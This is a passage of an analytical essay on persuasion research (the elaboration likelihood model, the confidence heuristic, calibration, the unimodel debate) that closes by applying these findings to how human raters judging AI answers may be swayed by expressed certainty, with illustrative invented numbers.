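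Blankenship and Craig suggest that readers interpreted the same words differently depending on the source. From a dean, "isn't it?" may sound certain, like a challenge to find something wrong with the argument. From a schoolchild, it may sound like self-doubt, which confirms the reader's low opinion of the source. If so, the result for the dean agrees with what Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues later found for falling intonation, that a source who seems sure invites more scrutiny.

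However, Blankenship and Craig did not ask the students how sure the author seemed. A question also invites an answer, whatever it implies about the person asking. In an earlier experiment, rhetorical questions had increased thinking when the topic mattered little to the audience.

The high school student's result may also have had less to do with credibility than with how closely people were already reading. When the editorial contained no tag questions, argument quality mattered more if the author was the student than if it was the dean. Blankenship and Craig had not expected this, and guessed that readers were surprised that a teenager supported an exam he might have to take. In a follow-up, 65 people did rate him as a more surprising advocate than the dean (5.68 against 4.95). His readers may therefore have been thinking hard from the start, which would have left the tag questions little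 room to increase scrutiny.

Blankenship and Craig conclude that the high school student's tag questions biased his readers' thoughts against the proposal. Their evidence is that these readers were thinking, since their listed thoughts predicted their attitudes with and without the tag questions. But Blankenship and Craig do not report whether the tag questions made those thoughts less favourable, which would be direct evidence of bias. A negative cue would also have lowered attitudes equally for both kinds of argument, although cues should have less effect on people who are reading closely.

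According to Blankenship and Craig, an earlier experiment by Blankenship and Holtgraves found that tag questions act as a cue when people have little motivation or ability to think. Hosman and Siltanen (2011), in *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion*, found that tag questions affected people's attitudes indirectly, by changing their thoughts and their impressions of the speaker. Together, the studies fit the multiple-roles postulate fairly well, but nobody tested all the roles with the same message and audience.

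### The confidence heuristic

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One gave moderate probabilities and was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that his stated confidence roughly matched how often he was right. The other gave extreme probabilities and was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the last two his confidence affected how much they thought he knew.

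Price and Stone called this rule the confidence heuristic. Someone who follows it assumes that the more confident of two sources knows more. This is somewhat reasonable, because an adviser who knows more about a company can give more extreme probabilities than a less informed one and still be right as often as those probabilities imply. An extreme forecast is therefore some evidence of knowledge until the adviser's record suggests otherwise.

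### When relying on certainty pays

A short calculation shows how much calibration matters. Suppose two advisers each answer 200 yes-or-no questions and get 150 right. Each says he is 90 per cent sure of 100 of his answers and 60 per cent sure of the other 100. The calibrated adviser gets 90 of the first hundred right and 60 of the second. The uncalibrated adviser gets 75 right in each hundred, so his stated certainty doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. Their client would get 70 of each hundred right without help. The table shows how many of the 200 she gets right under three policies.

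| What the client does | Calibrated adviser | Uncalibrated adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses her own answer | 140 | 140 |
| Always follows the adviser | 150 | 150 |
| Follows him only when he is 90 per cent sure | 160 | 145 |

The advisers are equally accurate, but the client gets ten more answers right by using the calibrated adviser's certainty and five fewer by using the uncalibrated adviser's. If she doesn't know which one she has hired, and the probability that he is calibrated is *p*, her expected gain is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is more than one third. At least with these numbers, she can reasonably rely on certainty without being convinced that the adviser is calibrated.

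A mistake should lower her estimate of *p*, the probability that the adviser is calibrated, if he was sure of his answer, and raise it slightly if he wasn't. Suppose she starts at 50 per cent and then learns that one of his answers was wrong. If he said he was 90 per cent sure, a calibrated adviser would make that mistake 10 per cent of the time and an uncalibrated one 25 per cent of the time. Her estimate should fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25), or about 29 per cent, which is low enough for her to stop relying on his certainty. If he said he was 60 per cent sure, the figures are 40 and 25 per cent, and her estimate should rise to about 62 per cent.

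### Witnesses whose mistakes come to light

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) report two experiments in which a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been sure about it. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the second experiment gave 103 participants conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses, one sure and one unsure. Participants at first found the sure witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible.

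The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but the participants apparently used it to judge how far each witness's certainty could be trusted in general. After two further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded more broadly that people at first assume certainty is a valid sign of being right, because they have nothing else to go on, and drop this assumption once they learn how well the witness's certainty has matched the facts.

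Using calibration, the match between a person's certainty and accuracy, appears to be harder than noticing certainty. Tenney and colleagues found in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* that five- and six-year-olds, like adults, judged informants by how sure they seemed and how often they were right. Only the adults also discredited informants whose certainty was a poor guide to their accuracy.

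Even an adult who knows how to use calibration may not have the right evidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how police officers could raise a witness's certainty before people understood the dangers of doing so. An officer might show a witness a line-up made up entirely of suspects and, when she hesitantly picked one, tell her that she was clearly right, which would make her more certain the next time someone asked. The jury would see only her later certainty, which came partly from the officer and was weak evidence of how well she remembered the face.

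### Advisers with a known track record

Witness experiments mostly use invented testimony and ask participants whom they believe. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, instead measured how far people changed their own answers. In their first experiment, 184 people, most of them students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs, spreading their guesses over fourteen ten-pound bands. They then saw an adviser's guess and could revise their own. They knew that the adviser had seen full-body photographs and so had better information. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $100.

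The experimenters assigned each participant one of four fictional advisers. A sure adviser was on average 95 per cent confident that the weight fell in the band he named, and an unsure one 30 per cent. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. For the last five, he was always right but did not say how confident he was, and participants no longer learned the true weight. This stage tested whether the adviser's early record still affected how much people relied on his advice.

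When participants could see advisers' track records, confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but participants gave low ratings to confident advisers who were inaccurate. If an adviser is calibrated at 95 per cent and his errors are independent, he will miss five times in a row only about three times in ten million, so five straight misses are overwhelming evidence that he is not calibrated. At 30 per cent he will do so about 17 times in a hundred, so five misses are weak evidence about whether he was honest about his uncertainty.

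In the second experiment, participants either got no feedback on the adviser's accuracy or had to pay for it. Under these conditions, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's past performance when he was more confident. They therefore checked least when checking would have been most useful, because wrong answers reveal poor calibration most clearly when the adviser was confident.

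The participants checked the adviser's record less, but he gave no arguments for them to scrutinise, so this result is compatible with the finding that a confident voice makes listeners weigh a speaker's arguments more closely. Someone may pay more attention to what a confident source says and still be less inclined to find out how often that source has been right.

### Uncertain advice and unconfident advisers

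If people reward certainty, advisers have a reason to hide their doubts. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested whether people punish uncertainty. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the outcome of a sports match. In most studies they made their own forecast and rated the quality of the advice, and in two they chose between advisers.

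Participants rated confident advisers more highly than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of possible outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. An adviser who says "the home team has a 70 per cent chance of winning" conveys that the match is uncertain without casting doubt on her own competence. If she says "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win", listeners doubt her competence, even though she may be just as well informed.

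Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". But when they chose directly between advisers, most preferred one whose advice expressed uncertainty to one whose advice was certain.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later studied numerical estimates with confidence intervals, ranges that probably contain the true value. In all but one of the studies that measured this, people were more likely to use an adviser's forecast instead of their own when the adviser's forecast included an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

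These findings are hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's, whose students preferred the adviser with the more extreme probabilities. The difference may come from what participants compared. Price and Stone showed students two sets of probabilities, and the more extreme set may have seemed to come from someone who knew more. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions about events that nobody can predict for sure, where a flat prediction may look careless. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the same participants moderate probabilities, extreme probabilities and flat predictions. It would need to use both sports results and questions that an expert can answer reliably.

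### Why advice experiments seldom identify the role

Sah and colleagues describe two accounts of why people trust a confident adviser. In one, people use the confidence heuristic as an effortless shortcut, which Sah and colleagues call a peripheral cue. In the other, people presume that the adviser is calibrated and perhaps reason deliberately from that presumption. Sah and colleagues note that both accounts predict that the more confident adviser will have more influence when people have no information about accuracy.

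The elaboration likelihood model adds three possible explanations for why a student might prefer Price and Stone's overconfident adviser. She may have hardly looked at his forecasts and gone by how sure he sounded, using his confidence as a cue. She may have treated his probabilities as an argument, since they would be relevant information about the stocks if he were calibrated. Or she may have thought hard about his record, but with a bias, excusing his misses as bad luck because he seemed to know what he was doing.

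People's reactions to learning that an adviser has been wrong also do not show whether his certainty acts as a cue. If they stop relying on it, they must have been drawing an inference from it, but a cue can also depend on an inference, as with the low-pitched speaker who had a sore throat.

Researchers could find out more by varying argument quality and distraction, as persuasion experiments do. In the weight-guessing task, the adviser could give either a strong reason for each guess, such as the width of the person's shoulders in the full-body photograph, or a weak one, such as the colour of the shirt. Half of the participants could memorise a long number while they worked. If certainty raised the adviser's influence equally with both kinds of reason, and only among the distracted participants, it would be acting as a cue. If it made the quality of the reasons matter more, it would be increasing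 scrutiny or making participants more confident in their own thoughts. The experiment would need at least eight groups, twice as many as the original.

Advice studies have occasionally limited or measured how much people think. Tenney and colleagues, who studied children and adults, gave some adults a secondary task while they judged informants. Persuasion researchers reduce elaboration in a similar way, but these participants judged the informants' credibility, and the study did not compare strong and weak arguments. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, looked at how reflectively people think. Reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, the reverse of the confidence heuristic. The effect disappeared when the situation itself involved little uncertainty.

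One explanation is that reflective people ask whether anyone could be that sure about the matter. If so, they are treating certainty as information to evaluate, as the argument role requires. But reflective thinking, like need for cognition, is a trait, and people who have more of it may also know more about forecasting. Perceived expertise also differs from influence. Sah and colleagues measured both because they suspected that people might say they disliked a confident but unreliable adviser and still move their estimates towards the adviser's.

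## Whether the roles are distinct, and whether the postulate can be tested

The advice experiments could not show whether people who trust a confident adviser are taking a shortcut or reasoning from the adviser's confidence. Some psychologists deny that the two differ in kind. If they are right, the cue and argument roles are the same, and there is no difference for an experiment to detect. Others accept that there are two processes but disagree about how they combine. A group of communication researchers objects more generally that a postulate with so many roles can explain any experimental result.

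### The single-process view

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, proposed the unimodel, a theory in which all persuasion is reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. Information is evidence for a person if she holds an "if this, then that" belief connecting it to the conclusion. In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, argues that governments should prohibit freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes that governments should prohibit anything that thins the ozone layer, so for him the claim about freon is evidence. Another has no such belief but thinks that experts are right, so for her the evidence is that Dr Smith is an expert.

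Petty and Cacioppo would put the first listener on the central route and the second on the peripheral route. Kruglanski and Thompson hold that both listeners are doing the same thing, combining a general rule with a particular fact. They compare cues and arguments to two forms of a painkiller. A caplet may work better than a tablet because it contains a larger dose, but the form itself makes no difference.

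In the unimodel, the equivalents of the dose are how long and complex the information is, when it arrives, how relevant the person thinks it is, and how easily the connecting rule comes to mind. Relevance varies between people, so a devout reader may find a sacred text's authority more relevant than a flawless secular argument, while a reader who distrusts institutions may prefer even a flawed argument to an expert's credentials.

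On this view, when the writer sounds sure about comprehensive exams, her certainty is evidence for any student who believes that sure people are usually right. If he starts to think harder, her certainty is still the same kind of influence, and the only difference is that he has more evidence to weigh it against.

Kruglanski and Thompson accept much of the multiple-roles postulate. They agree that one fact can fit several rules and can give someone a reason to think harder, and that early information can bias how people interpret later information. They reject only the idea that cues and arguments persuade through different processes.

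The 1981 exam experiment seems to contradict them, because personal relevance strengthened the effect of the arguments and weakened the effect of the source. They answer that the experimenters described the source in a short statement and then played eight developed arguments. A student with nothing at stake takes in little beyond the short, early item, while a student with a stake also takes in the long, later material, which outweighs what came first. Any two pieces of information should produce this pattern if one is short and early and the other long and late.

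They checked 13 prominent experiments, six associated with the elaboration likelihood model and seven with its closest rival, the heuristic-systematic model. In every one, they judged the cue easier to process than the arguments. The cue came before the arguments in nine experiments according to their text, or ten according to their table, and at the same time in the rest. Length was slightly less consistent, with the cue and arguments about equally long in two experiments.

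### Experiments with a long résumé

If length and difficulty explain the earlier results, a long description of the source should affect persuasion as long arguments usually do. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this with University of Maryland students, who read a one-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker and then his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. The résumé showed either that he had worked and published on the university curriculum (the expert version) or that his work was on physical education for young schoolchildren with special needs (the inexpert version). The letter always gave the same six arguments, two strong and four moderately weak.

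The first experiment varied whether the exams might come to the students' own university or only to distant ones. In the second, all the students were told that the exams might affect them, and half had to memorise a nine-digit number as a distraction. The third repeated the second and added a condition in which about 50 words replaced the one-page résumé. The table gives average attitudes on a scale from −4 to 4.

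| Experiment and condition | Inexpert source | Expert source | Effect of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: long résumé, exams at own university | −0.95 | 0.22 | +1.17 |
| 1: long résumé, exams elsewhere | −0.01 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| 2: long résumé, undistracted | −0.74 | 0.71 | +1.45 |
| 2: long résumé, distracted | 0.87 | 0.13 | −0.74 |
| 3: long résumé, undistracted | −1.05 | 0.81 | +1.86 |
| 3: long résumé, distracted | 0.65 | −0.43 | −1.08 |
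| 3: short description, undistracted | −0.52 | 0.57 | +1.09 |
| 3: short description, distracted | −0.78 | 1.08 | +1.86 |

The long résumé made the expert more persuasive only among students who had a reason to read it and were able to pay attention to it. In the 1981 experiment, expertise had helped mainly among students with nothing at stake. With the short description, distraction did not significantly change the effect of expertise.

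According to the unimodel, students who were too distracted or indifferent to take in a long résumé should have responded to both versions alike. In all three experiments, though, they agreed more with the physical education specialist, which is why the numbers are negative. In the first two, this could easily be chance. In the third, which had only about 16 students in each group, the reversal met the criterion Kruglanski and Thompson used for that experiment (p < 0.06). So part of their evidence that distraction changed the effect of expertise comes from a reversal their theory doesn't predict.

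Their fourth experiment left out information about the source's expertise. The 174 students received two one-sentence arguments for the exams, followed by a letter with six longer ones, and the quality of each set varied separately. Among students who might face the exams the following year, the gap between strong and weak arguments was 1.61 points for the long arguments and only 0.20 for the short ones. Among students whom the exams could not affect for ten years, the gaps were 0.08 for the long arguments and 1.27 for the short ones. The short arguments had the same kind of effect as cues in earlier research, although they were plainly arguments.

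Researchers usually infer elaboration, or careful reading, when strong arguments persuade people much more than weak ones. Here, though, the less involved students showed a wide gap with arguments that took almost no effort to read. The measure therefore seems to work only with a message long enough that a careless reader will miss the quality of its arguments.

### Whether the résumé biased the readers' thoughts

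The elaboration likelihood model can also explain the first three experiments. Mr Whittaker's letter mixed good and poor arguments, and according to the model, careful readers of mixed evidence are open to bias. A motivated student who had just read an expert's résumé might have interpreted the letter more favourably.

Kruglanski and Thompson tested this by asking the students to list their thoughts after they gave their attitudes. The long résumé affected attitudes by changing students' thoughts about the exams in general, including reasons for or against the exams that they came up with themselves, rather than their thoughts about the six arguments in the letter. Kruglanski and Thompson concluded that this was not central-route processing, because they thought the dual-process theorists used that term only for thinking about the arguments in the message.

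That reading of the elaboration likelihood model is too narrow. As Petty and Cacioppo use the term, a student who thinks up her own reason for the exams is elaborating. Kruglanski and Thompson themselves quote the rule that Petty, Schumann and colleagues gave their judges in the mood experiments, which was to delete thoughts "clearly irrelevant to the topic of the message". Judges following that rule would keep a student's own arguments about exams. By this standard, the thought lists fit biased processing among careful readers fairly well.

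The model has more trouble explaining the students who weren't thinking much. They should have used Mr Whittaker's expertise as a cue, but they didn't when the résumé was long. A defender can answer that a cue has to be easy to notice, and that someone who won't read a page won't learn from it that its subject is an expert. But a defender who says this accepts part of the unimodel's case, because whether something works as a cue then depends on how easy it is to process.

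### The reply, and later tests

Petty, Wheeler and Bizer replied in *Is There One Persuasion Process or More?* (1999), objecting mainly to Kruglanski and Thompson's definition of a cue as information outside the message's arguments. The elaboration likelihood model defines a cue by how readers use the information, so an experiment in which motivated readers study a long résumé doesn't contradict the model. Petty and his colleagues described the dispute as one between lumping and splitting. Any two processes look the same if described abstractly enough, so the useful question is whether separating them improves the predictions.

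Petty and Cacioppo's experiment on tuition fees gives one reason to treat the roles as distinct. If students with nothing at stake had judged the arguments in the same way as the other students, only less thoroughly, adding three weak arguments to three strong ones should have reduced their agreement less, but it should not have increased it. Instead their agreement increased, because they counted the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson could answer that these students applied a simple rule, that more reasons make a better case, to information that was easy to notice. The two descriptions fit the result equally well. But Petty and Cacioppo predicted the switch from weighing arguments to counting them before they ran the experiment, and the unimodel predicts it only if one adds that counting is easier than weighing.

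Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) responded to fifteen sets of commentators in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. Kruglanski's group then tested the unimodel further. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues argued in *Relevance Override* (2004) that earlier experimenters had usually chosen cues that were less relevant to the issue than their arguments. They found that among motivated people, the more relevant information, whether cue or argument, reduced the influence of the less relevant. In *Biased processing of persuasive information* (2007), Erb, Pierro and colleagues found that early arguments can bias how motivated people interpret later arguments and later information about the source. Kruglanski and Thompson had predicted this. It is compatible with the elaboration likelihood model, but researchers using that model had mostly looked for ways the source biases how people interpret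 the message.

The research on self-validation is harder for the unimodel to explain. If a person believes that experts are usually right, learning that a message came from an expert gives her more evidence for its conclusion. That evidence might add little, but it shouldn't make her agree less. Yet Tormala, Briñol and Petty found that when the arguments were weak, a credible source could be less persuasive than an unreliable one, apparently because it made readers more confident in their objections.

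One could defend the unimodel by adding a rule such as "if even an expert can offer only this, the case must be poor". But one could explain almost any result this way, because the theory allows people to hold any rule that connects a fact with a conclusion. Unless researchers measure which rules people hold before running the experiment, the unimodel is at least as flexible as the postulate it was meant to simplify.

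The dispute also affects the seventh postulate, that attitudes based on arguments last longer. Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker (1985) gave students either strong arguments from a prestigious source or weak arguments from a less prestigious one. The difference in attitudes lasted 10 to 14 days among students with a stake in the issue, but not among the others. Because good arguments always came with a good source, the experiment can't show that the arguments made the difference last. Kruglanski and Thompson predict that attitudes last when people think thoroughly, whether about arguments or about a source's credentials. They didn't retest their own students later, so their four experiments don't test this prediction.

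In practice, accepting the unimodel would change what an experimenter measures in research on expressed confidence. She would ask how relevant each reader thinks a source's certainty is, how easily he can notice it, and whether it reaches him before or after the reasons, rather than whether it is a cue or an argument. A supporter of the elaboration likelihood model could use all three measurements too.

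### Rules of thumb alongside careful thought

The heuristic-systematic model also has two processes, but one does not have to decrease as the other increases. Chaiken (1980) set out an early version in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. People who process a message heuristically apply a rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right or that people generally agree with people they like. The rule saves effort but leads to more mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to use it when being wrong would have minor consequences for them.

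The model's first evidence was weaker than summaries of it suggest. In the larger of Chaiken's two experiments, 183 students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for sleeping less or for changing the academic calendar. The number of arguments affected students who expected to discuss the topic later, and likability affected those who did not, but neither effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.24 for the number of arguments and 0.25 for likability). When the administrator was likable, four extra arguments raised opinion change by 1.18 points among students who did not expect to discuss the topic, and by only 0.59 among those who did.

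Chaiken's other measures support her better. Among students who expected a discussion, opinion change correlated positively with favourable thoughts about the message (0.41) and negatively with unfavourable thoughts (−0.32). These correlations were weaker and not significant among the other students. About ten days later, students answered a telephone survey that they thought was unrelated. Those with little at stake who had read the likable administrator's interview had lost more than a third of their initial opinion change, while students with more at stake had kept most or all of theirs.

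There was little evidence that students were following a rule of agreeing with people they liked. Among students with little at stake, the administrator's perceived expertise predicted opinion change better than his perceived attractiveness. In Chaiken's second experiment, students reported how much they typically agreed with people they liked, and overall, those with little at stake reported no more agreement than those with more at stake.

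In a later version of the model, Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly (1989) described how the two processes can combine. Careful thought may uncover evidence that contradicts the rule and weakens its influence, which they called attenuation. The rule may also bias how people interpret the arguments. Finally, the rule and the arguments may contribute separately, which they called additivity. The answering-machine experiment produced all three effects, depending on whether the message was clear and whether it contradicted the source's reputation.

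Petty and Cacioppo expect cues to lose influence as people think more, but Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly hold that a personal stake can also make people look harder for useful rules of thumb. As Kruglanski and Thompson note, Sorrentino and colleagues (1988) found that people with a strong "certainty orientation", a personality trait, were more influenced by a source's expertise when the issue was relevant to them. This is the opposite of the trade-off Petty and Cacioppo expect, though it held only for people with that trait.

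Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly also explained why experiments seldom detect additivity. In the usual design, an expert or a non-expert gives strong or weak arguments, so in two of the four groups the arguments contradict the source's reputation. Suppose strong arguments raise attitudes by 1 point and weak ones lower them by 1, while an expert adds half a point and a non-expert takes away half a point. If the source has no influence when the arguments contradict its reputation, average attitudes are 1.5 after strong arguments and −1 after weak ones for the expert, and 1 and −1.5 for the non-expert. The expert's overall advantage is then half a point instead of a full point, and a small experiment could easily miss it. Chaiken and her colleagues recommended adding groups with no information about the source, so that researchers can measure each effect separately where source and arguments agree.

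A rule can also influence people only if they know it, trust it and have it in mind. Reminding readers beforehand of times when experts were right should therefore increase the effect of an expert source. Some of Petty and Cacioppo's cues, such as pleasant feelings, work without a rule, so reminders should not change their effect.

According to Simply Psychology, people in Chaiken's model think only until they are as confident as they want to be. This could help predict whether a variable will increase or reduce scrutiny, which the fourth postulate does not specify. If a source's certainty gives readers enough confidence, they should stop thinking early and scrutinise the arguments less. That is only one way to apply the model, though, and Vaughan-Johnston et al. found that a more confident voice increased scrutiny at moderate elaboration.

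Petty replies that the elaboration likelihood model never required the two processes to exclude each other. He expects both to have some influence at most points on the continuum, and in 1994 he offered several reasons why cues might matter less as thinking increases. People who are thinking about arguments may have the cue less in mind when they form an opinion, the arguments may outweigh it, they may judge the cue less extremely because they have thought about it less, or they may decide it is not relevant. If the last reason is correct, the cue should keep its influence when careful readers think it is relevant.

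With these additions, the two models are hard to tell apart. They still make different predictions when careful readers receive a clear message with an irrelevant cue that doesn't contradict it. Under additivity, the cue should still have some influence, while Petty and Cacioppo expect little or none. A confident voice had no apparent effect in the photography programme experiment, which favours the elaboration likelihood model if the listeners found the message clear and the experiment was large enough to detect a small effect.

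### Whether any result could count against the postulate

The argument over testability grew out of a dispute about whether people can use cues and arguments together. James Stiff argued in a 1986 meta-analysis that they can and that the elaboration likelihood model did not allow for this. Petty and colleagues answered that the model did. In 1987, Stiff and Franklin Boster replied that a model that allows so many combinations can explain any outcome. Mark Hamilton, John Hunter and Boster published further criticisms in 1993, as did Mike Allen and Rodney Reynolds.

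Critics complain, according to Simply Psychology, that researchers can wait for the data and then name whichever role the variable seems to have played. In the shampoo experiment, for example, Petty and Cacioppo decided that the endorsers' looks had been an argument for the involved students only after seeing that looks mattered equally to both groups. If looks had mattered less to the involved students, the researchers could have called looks a cue, so no result of that experiment would have counted against the postulate.

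In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in the Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1993), Petty, Wegener and colleagues answered that the level of elaboration determines in advance which roles a variable can play. A researcher who has distracted her readers, for example, can't later say that the source biased their careful thinking. The table shows how much this rules out at each level.

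| Level of elaboration, set by the experimenter | Role the model allows | Result that would count against the model | What the model leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Peripheral cue | The variable changes attitudes only by changing thoughts about the arguments | Whether the cue attracts or repels |
| Moderate | Influence on the amount of thinking | The gap between strong and weak arguments stays the same | Whether people think more or less |
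| High | Argument, bias or self-validation | The variable changes attitudes but not people's thoughts or their confidence in them | Which role, and the direction of a bias |

The reply works best when elaboration is low, where only one role is available and researchers can look for evidence against it. When elaboration is high, they need to know more before the experiment, including whether the variable bears on the merits of what is advocated, whether the evidence is ambiguous and when people learn about the source. The experiment with the public-speaking and photography programmes meets the first of these requirements.

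Testing the postulate requires knowing how much people are thinking. Critics object that researchers often infer high elaboration from a large difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments, which is also the result they want to explain. Studies that assign people to think more or less avoid this circularity, because they need the difference only to check that the assignment worked. Researchers who study moderate elaboration could similarly include a group that reads the message without any information about the source. The difference in that group would show where on the elaboration continuum readers began.

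A related complaint is that the model defines argument quality by its effects. If a strong argument is one that provokes favourable thoughts in people who are paying attention, it is no discovery that strong arguments persuade such people. But researchers pretest the arguments on other readers, so the prediction about new people could fail. The model also predicts when the difference in effect between strong and weak arguments will shrink, which the definition does not guarantee. The criticism still has some force, because a pretest can identify a strong argument without explaining what makes it strong. Kruglanski and Thompson's explanation is that strong arguments are the ones people find more relevant to the conclusion.

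Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, according to Simply Psychology. On average, argument quality is therefore a fairly dependable test of how closely people read, but it can mislead in a particular design, as with the short arguments in Kruglanski and Thompson's fourth experiment.

### Where the direction of scrutiny comes from

Petty, Wegener and colleagues' reply is weakest at moderate elaboration, where the fourth postulate does not specify the direction of the effect. The postulate is consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding that people scrutinise experts more when they disagree with them, but it would have been equally consistent with the opposite.

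A calculation with invented numbers shows how this weakens the postulate. Suppose a researcher compares a sure writer with an unsure one at moderate elaboration, and the gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments can widen, narrow or stay the same. The table gives the probability of each result under a theory in which certainty acts only as a cue, under the postulate alone, and under the specific hypothesis that readers find a sure writer worth listening to.

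| Result | Certainty is only a cue | Postulate alone | Postulate plus the specific hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap widens | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gap narrows | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Gap stays the same | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A wider gap is eight times as probable under the postulate as under the cue theory, and sixteen times as probable under the specific hypothesis. The postulate gets half as much support because it splits its probability between two directions. An unchanged gap would count against it, being 4.5 times as probable under the cue theory. So the postulate's prediction about certainty at moderate elaboration can be tested, as long as the researcher fixes the level of elaboration first. If she doesn't, she can call an unchanged gap a cue effect, and very little then counts against the postulate.

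The calculation also shows the problem with choosing a hypothesis after seeing the result. If a researcher predicts only that the gap will change, then sees it widen and proposes that sure writers are worth listening to, she is claiming the 0.80 for a prediction she did not make. Clark and colleagues earned more credit by predicting the direction in advance. But if their prediction had failed, that would have counted against their hypothesis but not against the fourth postulate.

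Like many general theories in science, the postulate needs additional assumptions before it yields specific predictions, so a successful prediction about direction mostly supports those assumptions. An experiment with three levels of elaboration would test the postulate itself more directly.

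## What the roles predict when a person rates an AI's answer

AI companies pay people to judge their systems' answers. A rater may accept or reject a single answer, or choose the better of two. The company can use these judgements to train a reward model, which learns to score answers, and then use its scores to train the AI system. When an answer gives some sign of how sure the system is, the rater is in roughly the same position as a student reading the sure or the unsure writer, so the multiple-roles postulate should apply to her. This is an inference, because the experiments on voices and advisers did not use such raters. Researchers should spell out what it implies before they look at any ratings.

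The students judged a proposal, but the rater judges the answer itself, and what counts as a merit depends on what the company asks her. If the company asks whether the answer is correct, the system's certainty matters only as evidence. If it asks which answer is more helpful, a rater may reasonably prefer a direct answer because it is direct, so certainty becomes one of the merits.

A wrong answer can come with strong arguments, meaning reasons that careful readers like. Closer scrutiny will therefore help a rater only if she can find the mistake.

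### Time, stakes and the means of checking

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the conditions of paid rating, although its workers judged how sure sentences sounded, not whether they were right. Each survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had 105 sentences, and a worker could take up to five surveys. Some workers gave a confidence score of 100 to sentences that declined to answer, which should have scored 0 under the instructions. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 scores and kept 12,762 after removing those far from the typical judgement of careful workers. Some of the discarded scores may reflect honest disagreement about what "I believe" means. Still, a worker on her eightieth sentence is probably not near the top of the elaboration continuum.

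A rater has a reason to check an answer when she can earn a bonus for accuracy or knows that a colleague will review her work. Whether she can check it depends on her time, her knowledge and the kind of answer. She can look up the date of a treaty in seconds, but may need an hour to find out whether a summary of a contract leaves out an important clause. The table shows what the postulate seems to imply for different raters.

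| The rater's situation | Likely role of the AI's certainty | Expected effect of a sure answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried, little at stake, answer hard to check | Peripheral cue | She accepts more answers, right and wrong alike |
| Some time, undecided whether to check | Influence on the amount of thinking | The gap between right and wrong answers changes |
| Ample time, much at stake, answer easy to check | Little room for any role | Almost none |
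| Ample time, much at stake, evidence mixed | Bias, argument or self-validation | She reads the evidence more favourably, counts the certainty as evidence, or trusts her own verdict more |
| Ample time, much at stake, no means of checking | Cue or argument | She accepts more answers, right and wrong alike |

The rater in the last row wants to be right but lacks the ability to check the answer, like a reader who cares about a technical question but relies on the author's credentials. The postulate doesn't predict whether she treats the AI's certainty as a cue, by simply going along with it, or as an argument, by considering whether it is good evidence for the answer.

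A hurried rater may also judge an answer on its quality if it is easy to check. For example, a rater with ten seconds can still see that a sum is wrong. Kruglanski and Thompson's students judged one-sentence arguments on their quality even when they had nothing at stake.

The postulate does not predict the direction of the effect in the second row. A rater can check an answer's reasoning by reading it closely and its facts by looking them up. If she responds to certainty as people did to confident voices and confident advisers, she will read confident answers more closely but look up fewer of their facts. She would then catch more of their reasoning mistakes, such as an error in a calculation, and miss more of their false facts.

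### One hundred answers

Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. When the answers carry no sign of certainty, she accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. She accepts 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones, 68 in all. She judges 74 answers correctly, the 56 right ones she accepts and the 18 wrong ones she rejects.

Now suppose the same answers all sound confident. The table gives invented results for three of the roles. The halves in it are averages over many such batches.

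| Effect of the AI's certainty | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 (80%) | 12 (40%) | 68 | 74 |
| Peripheral cue | 63 (90%) | 15 (50%) | 78 | 78 |
| Raises scrutiny | 59.5 (85%) | 7.5 (25%) | 67 | 82 |
| Lowers scrutiny | 52.5 (75%) | 16.5 (55%) | 69 | 66 |

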